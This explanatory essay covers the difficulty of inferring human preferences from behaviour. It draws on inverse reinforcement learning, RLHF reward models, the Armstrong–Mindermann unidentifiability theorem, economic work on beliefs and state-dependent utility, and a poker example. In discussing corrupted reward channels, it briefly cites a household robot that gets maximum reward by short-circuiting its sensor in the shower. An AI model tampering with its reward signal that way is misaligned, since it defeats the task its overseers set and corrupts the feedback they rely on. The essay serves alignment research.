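# Assumptions about human-like information processing when inferring human preferences from behaviour

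## What preference inference assumes about the agent

Preference inference uses an agent's actions, statements or choices to work out what the agent wants. Economists do it when they infer a shopper's tastes from his purchases. Engineers of recommender systems do it when they assume that the item a user is most likely to click is the one he finds most rewarding. AI developers do it when they ask people which of two chatbot answers is better and train the chatbot on their judgments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects all of these practices with rational choice theory, the view that people act to satisfy their preferences as far as they can.

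Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's wants give rise to its actions. Most such models assume that observations change beliefs, that beliefs and values together produce actions, and that values stay roughly fixed throughout. This raises the questions of whether people work this way and, if they don't, how that affects the inferred preferences.

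### Rewards, policies and planners

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the agent values taking that action there. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it.

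Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inferring a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Even under this assumption, a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy equally good. To choose from the set, they used a heuristic that favours rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

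Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the standard reasons for inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour. A machine may have to outperform the people it learned from or work in surroundings they never faced, and a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is. For example, a robot that has inferred that a cook wanted a soft-boiled egg can plan new movements in a different kitchen, where copying the cook's movements would fail.

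People do make mistakes, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann add a third object, the planner. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, with all the agent's skill, error and bias. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

p(R) = π

At best, the observer knows the agent's policy π, and she wants to infer its reward function R. The planner p, which maps R to π, is also unknown, so she has one equation and two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that R is unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of behaviour can determine it, even if the observer favours simple explanations. Every working method therefore assumes something about the planner.

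### The Boltzmann formula

By far the most common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are likelier but never certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general account of reward learning on it. In its simplest form the probability of choosing option c is

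P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward that c leads to, the sum runs over every option c′ that the agent had, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better ones. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit, the agent always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for an agent who on average comes within a fixed margin of the best; a wider margin gives a lower β.

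Suppose a commuter can drive home over a bridge, which has the better view, or through a tunnel, which saves ten minutes. An observer wants to infer whether she cares more about the view or the time. His two hypotheses are that the bridge is worth one unit of reward more to her than the tunnel, and that it is worth one unit less. He sets β to 1. If she cares more about the view, she takes the bridge with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. If she cares more about the time, the probability is about 0.27.

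The observer starts at even odds. Each evening on the bridge multiplies the odds for the view by e, so he is 73% sure after one evening and 95% sure after three, when the odds are about 20 to 1.

If he had set β to 3, one evening would have given him the same 95%. He cannot determine β from the commuter's choices between these two routes, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward. Someone who takes the bridge on 73% of evenings may value it one unit more than the other route and choose with β = 1, or value it a third of a unit more and choose with β = 3.

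In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon and colleagues show that many other kinds of behaviour can be interpreted the same way. When a person switches a robot off, the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop at that moment and stay still rather than carry on with what it was about to do. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of preferences, since someone made the effort to arrange them. These inferences depend on which options the observer thinks the person had. In an explicit comparison the observer knows both options, but in a demonstration he has to assume that the person was choosing among all the things she could have done, and if he gets that list wrong he may get the reward wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses the formalism, applying it to six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and corrections.

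The two-option case is also the heart of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. No fact settles which is better, so a person has to pick. Developers collect many such verdicts and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single score. As Lambert sets it out, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is

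P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. The training penalty for each recorded verdict is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scored the winning poem one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner one point below. Training adjusts the scores until the penalties are small, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Lambert points out that the problem is closely related to IRL, although researchers mostly treat the two as separate fields.

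### The commuter who had not heard the news

Suppose the commuter's tunnel closed for repairs last month and has since reopened, but she has not heard. She would much rather save the ten minutes, but she takes the bridge every evening and never passes the tunnel, so she never finds out it is open. The observer knows it is open. After three evenings he is 95% sure of the wrong conclusion about her preference, and after ten his odds in favour of it are about 22,000 to 1.

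β doesn't help him. It makes allowance for random slips, and hers is the same mistake each time. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point against noisy rationality in general: repeated suboptimal actions throw the inference off. What the observer did wrong was to credit the commuter with his own beliefs, and the formula invites him to. In the full version that Jeon and colleagues give, r(c) becomes the expected reward of wherever c leads, and the expectation runs over a mapping from options to outcomes that the designer writes down. The person making the choice has no separate beliefs about where her options lead.

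The obvious remedy is to observe the driver in more situations. When the radio announces that the tunnel is open, she will switch to it if she is in a hurry, but not if she is driving her current route for the views.

The question of how human-like an agent's internal workings must be grew out of Stuart Armstrong's 2018 reply to an objection. In *Poker example*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he had described a card player called Alice whose play fits two opposite motives. The objection was that her behaviour away from the table would soon show which motive she had. Armstrong replied in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, subtitled "non-human Alice" and published on 11 December according to the index of GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the forum. He agreed that wider observation would probably reveal a human Alice's motive, but argued that this is because observers already model other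 people in very specific and narrow ways, and in much the same ways as one another. Without those assumptions, he argued, an agent could behave exactly like an Alice with one motive while having the other.

The radio test works only if the announcement changes what the commuter believes about the tunnel, not what she cares about. If the news could also make her value saving time more, we could infer nothing from her switch about what she wanted the week before.

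### The standard arrangement

So the observer relies on an assumption about which parts of an agent receive which information and what each part passes on. The standard version of this assumption can be drawn as a diagram with four arrows.

- observations → beliefs
- beliefs → action selector
- preferences → action selector
- action selector → action

For an ideal agent, the arrows missing from the diagram matter as much as the ones present. No arrow runs from observations to preferences, so new information changes the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. There is also no arrow from preferences to beliefs, so wanting something to be true does not make the agent more confident that it is.

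The graph assumes that observations don't change the agent's preferences, where preferences are what the agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A man who sees rain may start to want an umbrella, but only because his beliefs have changed and the umbrella is now a means to staying dry, which he cared about before the rain started. In the notation above, these preferences are R, and everything else in the graph, including the updating of beliefs, belongs to the planner p.

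The graph is close to the way people explain one another's behaviour, by attributing beliefs, wants and feelings to each other. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind, or mentalizing. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models it as a joint inference, in which an observer works out from an actor's movements what the actor believes, wants and can see. If people get by with such a model, that is some evidence that it predicts behaviour well enough for everyday purposes. It is much weaker evidence that the brain has separate parts for beliefs and preferences, connected as the graph's arrows show.

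### Six claims that can fail separately

A structural assumption is an assumption about which parts an agent has, what they do and how they connect. The standard arrangement makes at least six of them. An agent can violate one and satisfy the rest, and how much this harms the inference varies from case to case, so it is useful to consider them separately. If any of them is false of the agent, the observer's behavioural model is misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the agent really works.

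**(a) Beliefs and preferences are distinct parts.** This assumption lets the observer ask about R at all, because it means R could have been different while the beliefs stayed the same. A man who calls a neighbourhood "rough" may be guessing at its crime rate and expressing dislike in a single thought. If nothing in his head separates the two, an observer can split the thought into a belief and a preference in several ways, each implying different preferences.

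**(b) Observations move beliefs towards the truth.** If this is true, the observer can infer a person's beliefs from the facts in front of her. The commuter was wrong only because no news of the tunnel had reached her. The claim fails more seriously when evidence makes a belief less accurate, as when a gambler who has just seen red come up six times grows surer that black is due. Forgetting can also make beliefs less accurate. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour as the result of an imperfect memory, and builds that memory into the model of the agent. This approach depends on an accurate memory model, and according to the paper's discussion, the one in its experiments is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents.

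**(c) Preferences barely change during observation.** The observer multiplied the odds from each evening because he assumed that the same R lay behind every drive home. But a listener who disliked a song in March may love it by May just because the radio kept playing it. Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift" with experience, and that the way a screen displays the choices can also sway them. He also mentions that judges' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, while the training procedure treats each judgment as independent of the last. How much drift an observer can ignore presumably depends on how long he watches. The commuter's taste in roads is unlikely to change in a week, but the observer can't assume it will stay the same for ten years.

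**(d) Wants do not distort beliefs.** This assumption lets an observer hold a person's beliefs fixed while comparing hypotheses about her preferences. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be a musician so badly that he overestimates her talent. When he pays for a conservatory place, an observer who treats his confidence as an unbiased forecast will underestimate how much he wants this, because the desire produced the confidence. The observer can no longer infer the father's beliefs from the facts alone, since each hypothesis about what he wants implies different beliefs.

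**(e) Both beliefs and preferences reach the action.** Unless this holds, some acts are not evidence about R. A woman who sets out for the dentist but absent-mindedly drives to her office has not shown that she would rather be at work. Reflexes are a clearer example of the same problem. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* remarked that somebody has to decide how far reflexes embody values. Armstrong replied that he did not think they embody values at all, though he would count a person's attitude towards her own reflexes. That may well be the right approach, but it is still a decision about which behaviour to leave out, and the observer has to make it before inferring anything about R from the data.

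**(f) The agent knows its own values.** The Boltzmann formula uses the true reward in its exponent, but a real person has at most an estimate of it. A student can choose law, work hard at it, and discover in her third year that she never wanted to be a lawyer. A commenter under *Poker example* raised a harder case, in which a person torn between two nearly equal desires later rationalises that she wanted whichever one she got. She may have had no settled value to know when she chose.

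*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the dependence on (f) precise. According to the paper, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to estimate its reward or the value of its actions perfectly, which people with bounded powers of reasoning do not do. The paper then examines what an observer can infer from an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero, he can in general infer its favourite action in each situation but nothing about how it ranks the rest. If he instead assumes that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, he can infer the whole reward function, including that ranking, with a bound on the error that depends on how often the learner visited each situation.

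## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the arrangement

Suppose the observer runs the radio test and learns the commuter's whole policy for the drive home. She takes the tunnel if the radio has announced that it is open, and the bridge if the radio hasn't mentioned the tunnel. He now knows what she does in every situation, so he will learn nothing more by watching her on other evenings.

He will probably conclude that she wanted to save the ten minutes all along and just hadn't heard the news, but her behaviour alone doesn't prove it. Two arguments support this point. The first, from the theory of IRL, relies on the possibility that people make mistakes. The second, from economics, applies even to perfectly rational agents.

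### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann put the observer in the same position. He knows the policy π perfectly, and he also knows how actions lead to outcomes. They call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, some reward function R gives p(R) = π.

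The first part holds because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, so it produces π for any R. The second part is true by definition, since "p can produce π" just means that p produces it from some reward function. So the policy rules out only the planners that could never produce it, and no reward functions.

IRL has other ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the agent's ranking of outcomes, so it is harmless. An observer can largely resolve the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. This remedy fails if the agent may be making mistakes, because what she does in a new environment is just more of her policy, and Theorem 1 already covers her whole policy.

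A planner that ignores its input is absurd as an account of a person. But the observer needs some reason to reject it, and her behaviour can't supply one. In terms of probability, he wants to know how likely the policy would be if her reward function were R:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is how plausible he found each planner before he saw her act. Without P(p), the expression is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

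### Three degenerate explanations of the commuter

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as a description of a person. The table shows the reward each pair assigns to the commuter's options, alongside the explanation the observer finds natural.

| Situation and route | Wants to save time | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
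| No news, bridge (her choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No news, tunnel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel announced, bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel announced, tunnel (her choice) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the natural explanation, her planner picks the route she believes to be faster, so she makes a mistake whenever there is no news.

In the indifferent pair, her reward is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing, and her planner returns the policy. She drives by habit, and her rule about the radio is part of that habit.

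The greedy pair explains her behaviour entirely through the reward function. The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this reading, she wants to take the bridge when the radio is silent and the tunnel when it isn't, and she gets exactly what she wants every evening.

The anti-greedy pair negates both the reward and the planner. In each situation, her actual choice is worth −1 and the alternative is worth 0, and the planner picks the option with the lower value. Under this pair, she always takes the route home she dislikes more.

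These explanations differ in how information flows as well as in what she wants. In the greedy pair, the news changes her values directly, through the arrow from observations to preferences that the standard arrangement leaves out, and beliefs play no role. In the indifferent pair, preferences don't affect actions. The natural explanation is the only one in which the news works by correcting a belief. If the observer can't choose between the columns of the table, he also can't tell which parts of her receive which information.

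In an earlier forum post, Armstrong described an agent whose entire program fits in one sentence. It repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. Perhaps it always wanted the button it started with, and the outsider overrides it, which Armstrong compares to coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wanted the other button, and the outsider frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button it enjoys. All three readings predict the same presses.

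### What a wrong guess can cost

Which explanation is right matters to anyone who plans to act on the inferred reward function. Suppose a self-driving car takes over the commuter's next ten trips, and either the tunnel is worth 1 to her and the bridge 0, or the other way round. Regret is the amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan for her true reward function. If the car takes the tunnel k times, its regret is 10 − k if she prefers the tunnel and k if she prefers the bridge. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and no plan can guarantee a regret below half the maximum of 10.

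Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general version. They were studying machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower and short-circuiting its sensor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot acts for t steps, and the signal may be wrong in any way at all. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image:

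1. Replace the true reward R with 1 − R, and change the fault in the sensor so that the robot gets the same readings as before. Since it can't tell the two worlds apart, it acts the same way in both.
2. If it earns a true total of G in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
3. Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn in the original world and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m.
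4. The robot's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m.

M − m is the most that any policy could lose in the original world. Choosing the world where this loss is largest gives the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to preference inference by treating behaviour as a corrupted signal of what the agent wants. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a related theorem. In its very small example, the agent can hedge only by alternating between two states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever reward function is true.

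The bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a real system would lose half of anything. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the signal has no connection to the truth. The practical question is whether a mild assumption restores that connection.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the usual candidate for choosing between explanations that fit the same behaviour, fails for inferring preferences. Scientists rely on it elsewhere because any set of data fits endless absurd theories, and they get by through preferring simple ones.

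They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any compatible pair, for instance the one that describes the commuter best. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy. That takes one short instruction, so the policy can be at most slightly more complex than the pair.
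2. Build the degenerate pairs from the policy. For the indifferent pair, write "always return this policy" and a reward of 0. For the greedy pair, write "return 1 if the action is what the policy does, otherwise 0", and add a loop that tries every action and keeps the best. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the pair in step 1 by at most a small constant, c. Since step 1 allowed any compatible pair, no explanation of her behaviour can be more than c bits simpler than the degenerate ones.

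They add a separate result about signs. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So if a badly informed commuter who wants to save time fits the behaviour, so does a badly informed commuter who wants to waste time and always aims for the outcome she likes least. Reversing both parts adds at most two minus signs to the explanation, and may add nothing. Programmers can write the same routine as maximising a gain or minimising a loss, and a list of losses is as short as a list of gains. An observer who judges explanations by length alone therefore has no reason to think that the numbers stand for what she wants rather than what she dreads. This part of the argument is the hardest to answer, because it applies even if the right explanation is otherwise the simplest one.

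Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. We could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slow because it has to run the policy once for every available action to score them all, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed it up if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but an explanation can meet that requirement by treating the commuter as indifferent when the radio is silent and greedy when it isn't.

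### Where the argument is weakest

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false in some languages, since someone could design one in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair. They restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations in steps 1 and 2 are short, and admit that deciding what counts as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. This weakness seems tolerable, because a designer who picks a language that makes the right answer short has already put in the knowledge that the observer was supposed to get from the data.

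The constant c causes more trouble, because in the standard formal version of Occam's razor every extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. A pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. If the reasonable pair were the simplest by even twenty bits, Occam's razor would favour it over the three degenerate pairs. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgments about rationality, and they note that anyone who could formalise that would probably have solved the whole problem.

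One of the paper's three arguments for the conjecture is that human irrationality is intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to get all such details right. But this only shows that the reasonable pair is long. The policy is also long, because it has to include every one of those odd payments.

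Another argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without finding one. This is weak evidence, because nobody has written down a complete human policy either.

The remaining argument is better. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and individuals change their answers when the order of the questions changes. If two judges who knew a person's whole policy would still disagree about which parts reflect wants and which reflect errors, then their judgements depend on something that isn't in the policy.

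### The information argument

Armstrong later developed this last thought in a short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He claims that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her policy, so nobody can deduce them from the policy alone. The missing information has to come from normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about her values or biases that observation can't supply.

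Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates the claim with a buyer who bids for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. When the labels describe the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour", she bids $6 for the milk and $4 for the dark. Without those words, she bids $4 for the milk and $6 for the dark. She may prefer dark chocolate but be put off by the word "sour", or she may prefer milk chocolate but confuse the two bars when the labels don't describe them. There is a fact about which pair of bids was the mistake, but we could not tell from further bids, because these four are her complete policy.

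A real person's policy does not settle a vast number of such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann express them as a regret for each situation. Under the natural explanation, the commuter's regret is 1 when there is no news and 0 after the announcement. In each degenerate pair, her regret is the same in every situation, so those pairs contain no detailed record of her errors.

A commenter on the post objected that human behaviour might hold enough information to reveal a person's beliefs and preferences, since it holds a lot of information that we normally regard as irrelevant to them. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want to" (the greedy pair again) explains all of the behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

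The reply is inconclusive, because an explanation can contain more information than the data without being longer than the shortest description of the data. A table of tide heights doesn't list how much of each tide is due to the moon and how much to the sun, but the shortest program that prints a century of such tables probably has separate terms for the moon and the sun, because tides work that way. Similarly, if wants and errors are separate parts of how the brain works, the shortest program for a person's policy might compute them separately. An observer using Occam's razor might therefore find the standard arrangement in people who have it. He would still have to work out which part was which and what sign the wants had, and he couldn't tell in advance that he was dealing with such a person.

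Some readers of Armstrong's earlier post wanted to add obvious constraints to Occam's razor. One commenter had picked up a knife that morning and chosen to make a sandwich over a stab in the gut, and thought this was surely enough to dismiss the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but answered that a great many remain and that many of them are simpler than the right one. He argued that an observer who keeps adding examples until only the right one is left has in effect written it by hand. The commenter didn't accept that so many examples would be needed, and neither of them had a formal argument.

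Armstrong suggested that an AI that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, the answer was no, though this method would probably come much closer than other approaches.

### What bets reveal about rational agents

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on the idea that a person's bets reveal the probabilities she assigns to events. His ideal agent is fully rational. For each option, she considers every possible state of the world, multiplies how much the outcome would be worth to her in that state (its utility) by the state's probability, and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

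The same dollar may be worth more to a person in one situation than in another. Suppose Nora and Tom live in a village where the council may open a railway station. Nora would use the trains to visit friends in the city, so money is worth twice as much to her if the station opens. Tom spends his money on his garden, which the noise would spoil, so money is worth half as much to him if it opens.

| | Probability that it opens | Utility of $1 if it opens | Product | Probability that it doesn't | Utility of $1 if it doesn't | Product |
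|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tom | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If a bet pays x dollars when the station opens and y dollars when it doesn't, both of them value it at x + 0.5y, so no such bet can distinguish them. For example, both will risk $5 to win $3 on the station opening, since 3 − 2.5 is positive, but neither will risk $7 to win the same $3, since 3 − 3.5 is negative. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same will infer, wrongly in both cases, that they think the station is 67% likely to open.

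The trick works for any beliefs. If p(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u_s her utility there, then for any other probabilities q(s) that are never zero, the utilities

u′_s = (p(s) / q(s)) · u_s

lead to exactly the same choices, because multiplying by q(s) cancels the division. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that even the classic test for a 50% belief fails. Suppose a woman doesn't mind which side of a bet she takes. It seems to follow that she thinks the two outcomes equally likely. But suppose also that a euro will buy one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. If the observer watches her bet in dollars and treats a dollar as having constant value, he infers a probability of one half. If he watches her bet in euros and treats a euro as having constant value, he infers one third.

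According to Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, Savage told the economist Robert Aumann in a letter that the problem was serious, "but I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Researchers since then have usually assumed that utility doesn't depend on the state. Karni criticises this assumption in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* as a substantial loss of generality.

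### New evidence does not separate them

Nora and Tom might become distinguishable as they learn more. Suppose both know that a surveyor will visit with probability 0.9 if the council is going to open the station, and 0.3 if it isn't. The surveyor arrives. Using Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies their old probability that the station will open by 0.9 and their old probability that it won't by 0.3, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nora's probability that the station will open rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Tom's from 0.8 to about 0.92.

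Nora's products are now 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Tom's are about 1.15 and 0.19. The ratio is 6 to 1 for both, and only the ratio affects their choices. Before the visit, each would risk up to $2 to win $1 on the station. Now each will risk up to $6. Their ratios must still match because the evidence multiplies both people's products by the same two numbers, and the final rescaling affects all of one person's options equally.

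The observer also could not have told Nora and Tom apart by offering them bets on the surveyor's visit beforehand. Nora thought the visit had a 60% probability and Tom 78%, but a dollar paid if the surveyor came was worth 1.05 to each of them, because its value still depended on whether the station would open.

All of this assumes that the evidence changes their beliefs but not their utilities, as in the standard arrangement. Tom may also depart from that arrangement in a way his bets don't show. He may think the station is 80% likely because of his evidence, or because his dread of it has raised his estimate from 50%. In the second case his wants are distorting his beliefs, but he still bets exactly like Nora, whose beliefs may not be distorted at all.

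### What can separate them

Nora and Tom behave differently once they can influence the council. Suppose each has $100 whatever happens, and the table covers every way the decision matters to them. Both believe that a letter-writing campaign would raise the station's chances by ten percentage points. The campaign would raise Nora's expected utility from 150 to (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) × 100 = 160 and lower Tom's from 150 to (0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 2.5) × 100 = 137.5. Nora will therefore write in favour of the station, and Tom will write against it.

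The observer can even recover their beliefs by promising each of them an extra dollar if the station opens. As a bet, that dollar is worth 1 to both. But it makes the campaign more attractive by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to Nora and by 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 to Tom. Dividing 0.1 by these figures gives 0.5 and 0.8, their original probabilities.

Economists call such influence over the states *moral hazard*, and Jacques Drèze proposed using it to identify beliefs in 1961. Drèze and Rustichini, in a survey of the field, conclude that choices don't identify an agent's probabilities when she has no influence over the states. Baccelli argues that under certain assumptions an observer can identify beliefs without such influence, contrary to the common view that it is the only solution. In a separate paper, Baccelli also concludes that moral hazard is not sufficient in general. The calculation above, for instance,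 required the observer to know how far Nora and Tom thought the letters would shift the odds. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli claims that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, such as preferences between hypothetical situations.

Tsakas proposes a different method and explains it with the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together.

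So Tsakas adds a second unknown. The husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so ordinary bets can reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely if he recovers and 40% likely if he doesn't. These must average out at 50%, so she must give him a 25% chance of recovering during the trial, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. She must then give him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also the chance she gave him before the trial. Money must therefore be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

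A hopeful wife and a despairing one could make the same insurance decision, and the trial can distinguish them only under new assumptions. The wife must accept the 50% figure, believe that the placebo changes nothing, and have no other stake in which treatment her husband got. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't verify these assumptions, but claims that they are much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally in both cases.

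All the explanations give the same prediction about which insurance she will buy, so the difference between them matters only when someone uses the inferred beliefs and utilities for another purpose. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) describes an employer-like figure who designs an incentive contract using the wrong beliefs and utilities for the agent. The contract can then lead the agent to act against the designer's interests.

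### How the two arguments differ

If the observer knew that the commuter never made mistakes, Theorem 1 would matter much less, because he would know her planner and could narrow down her reward function by watching her in enough environments. But Nora and Tom never make mistakes, and their bets still don't reveal what they believe or value.

However, the argument from betting leaves less undetermined than Theorem 1, which permits every reward function, including the exact opposite of the true one. The factor p(s)/q(s) is always positive, so whichever explanation the observer picks, Nora prefers more money to less both with the station and without it. The only thing he cannot infer is how the two states compare.

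The letter-writing campaign lets the observer tell Nora from Tom only if he can assume that each does what they judge best. If he must also allow for the anti-greedy planner, Nora's letters supporting the station are consistent with her dreading it and always doing what she likes least.

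## Agents that behave like humans but process information differently

Hardly anyone would accept the anti-greedy planner as a description of a person. The card player in Armstrong's poker example is more believable, because she always does what makes sense given her beliefs and wants. But her play fits more than one combination of beliefs and wants.

### One hand of poker

Alice is playing Texas hold 'em, in which each player makes the best hand she can from two private cards and five shared face-up cards. Only Alice and Bob are still in the hand. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only with a straight flush (five consecutive cards of one suit), which he has if he holds two particular cards. He has been playing very confidently and has just raised. Alice doesn't have enough money to raise him back, so she can either call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the pot).

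She can judge Bob's cards by the odds or by his manner. The 45 cards she can't see make 990 possible pairs, and only one of them beats her. But his manner may lead her to conclude that he quite likely has that pair.

She also has two possible motives. She may want the money, or she may want to lose as much as she can because she wants to take Bob home and thinks he will be more receptive to her advances if he wins this hand.

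| | Expects to win | Expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants to please Bob by losing | Fold | Call |

Each action appears once in every row and column, so her call rules out two of the four combinations of motive and belief, but it doesn't rule out either motive or either belief.

Suppose an observer is 90% sure that Alice wants the money. He also thinks it 80% likely that she expects to win, whatever her motive. If she wants the money, she will then call with probability 0.8, and if she wants Bob, with probability 0.2. She calls, and Bayes' rule gives

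P(money | call) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

If he thinks it only 20% likely that she expects to win, the same call lowers his probability that she wants money to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, instead of raising it. If he had thought it 50% likely, the call would not have changed that probability, and if he had thought it 10% likely, the call would have lowered it to 0.5.

Two observers could start with the same opinion of Alice's motive, watch the same call, and finish at 97% and 69% if they disagree only about which information shapes her beliefs, the odds or Bob's face.

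They could ask her, but people have strong reasons to lie about both sex and poker strategy. Her earlier hands may not help either. If she played hard to win them, she may have wanted the money, or she may have thought that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. A third option, such as raising to scare Bob into folding, would provide more evidence, but it would also add more possible beliefs about Bob's reaction and more possible motives, such as a dislike of risk.

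### What a glimpse of Bob's cards would show

Still, *Figuring out what Alice wants* lists some behaviour beyond this one hand that would normally reveal her preferences: how she responds when Bob flirts, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she catches sight of his cards.

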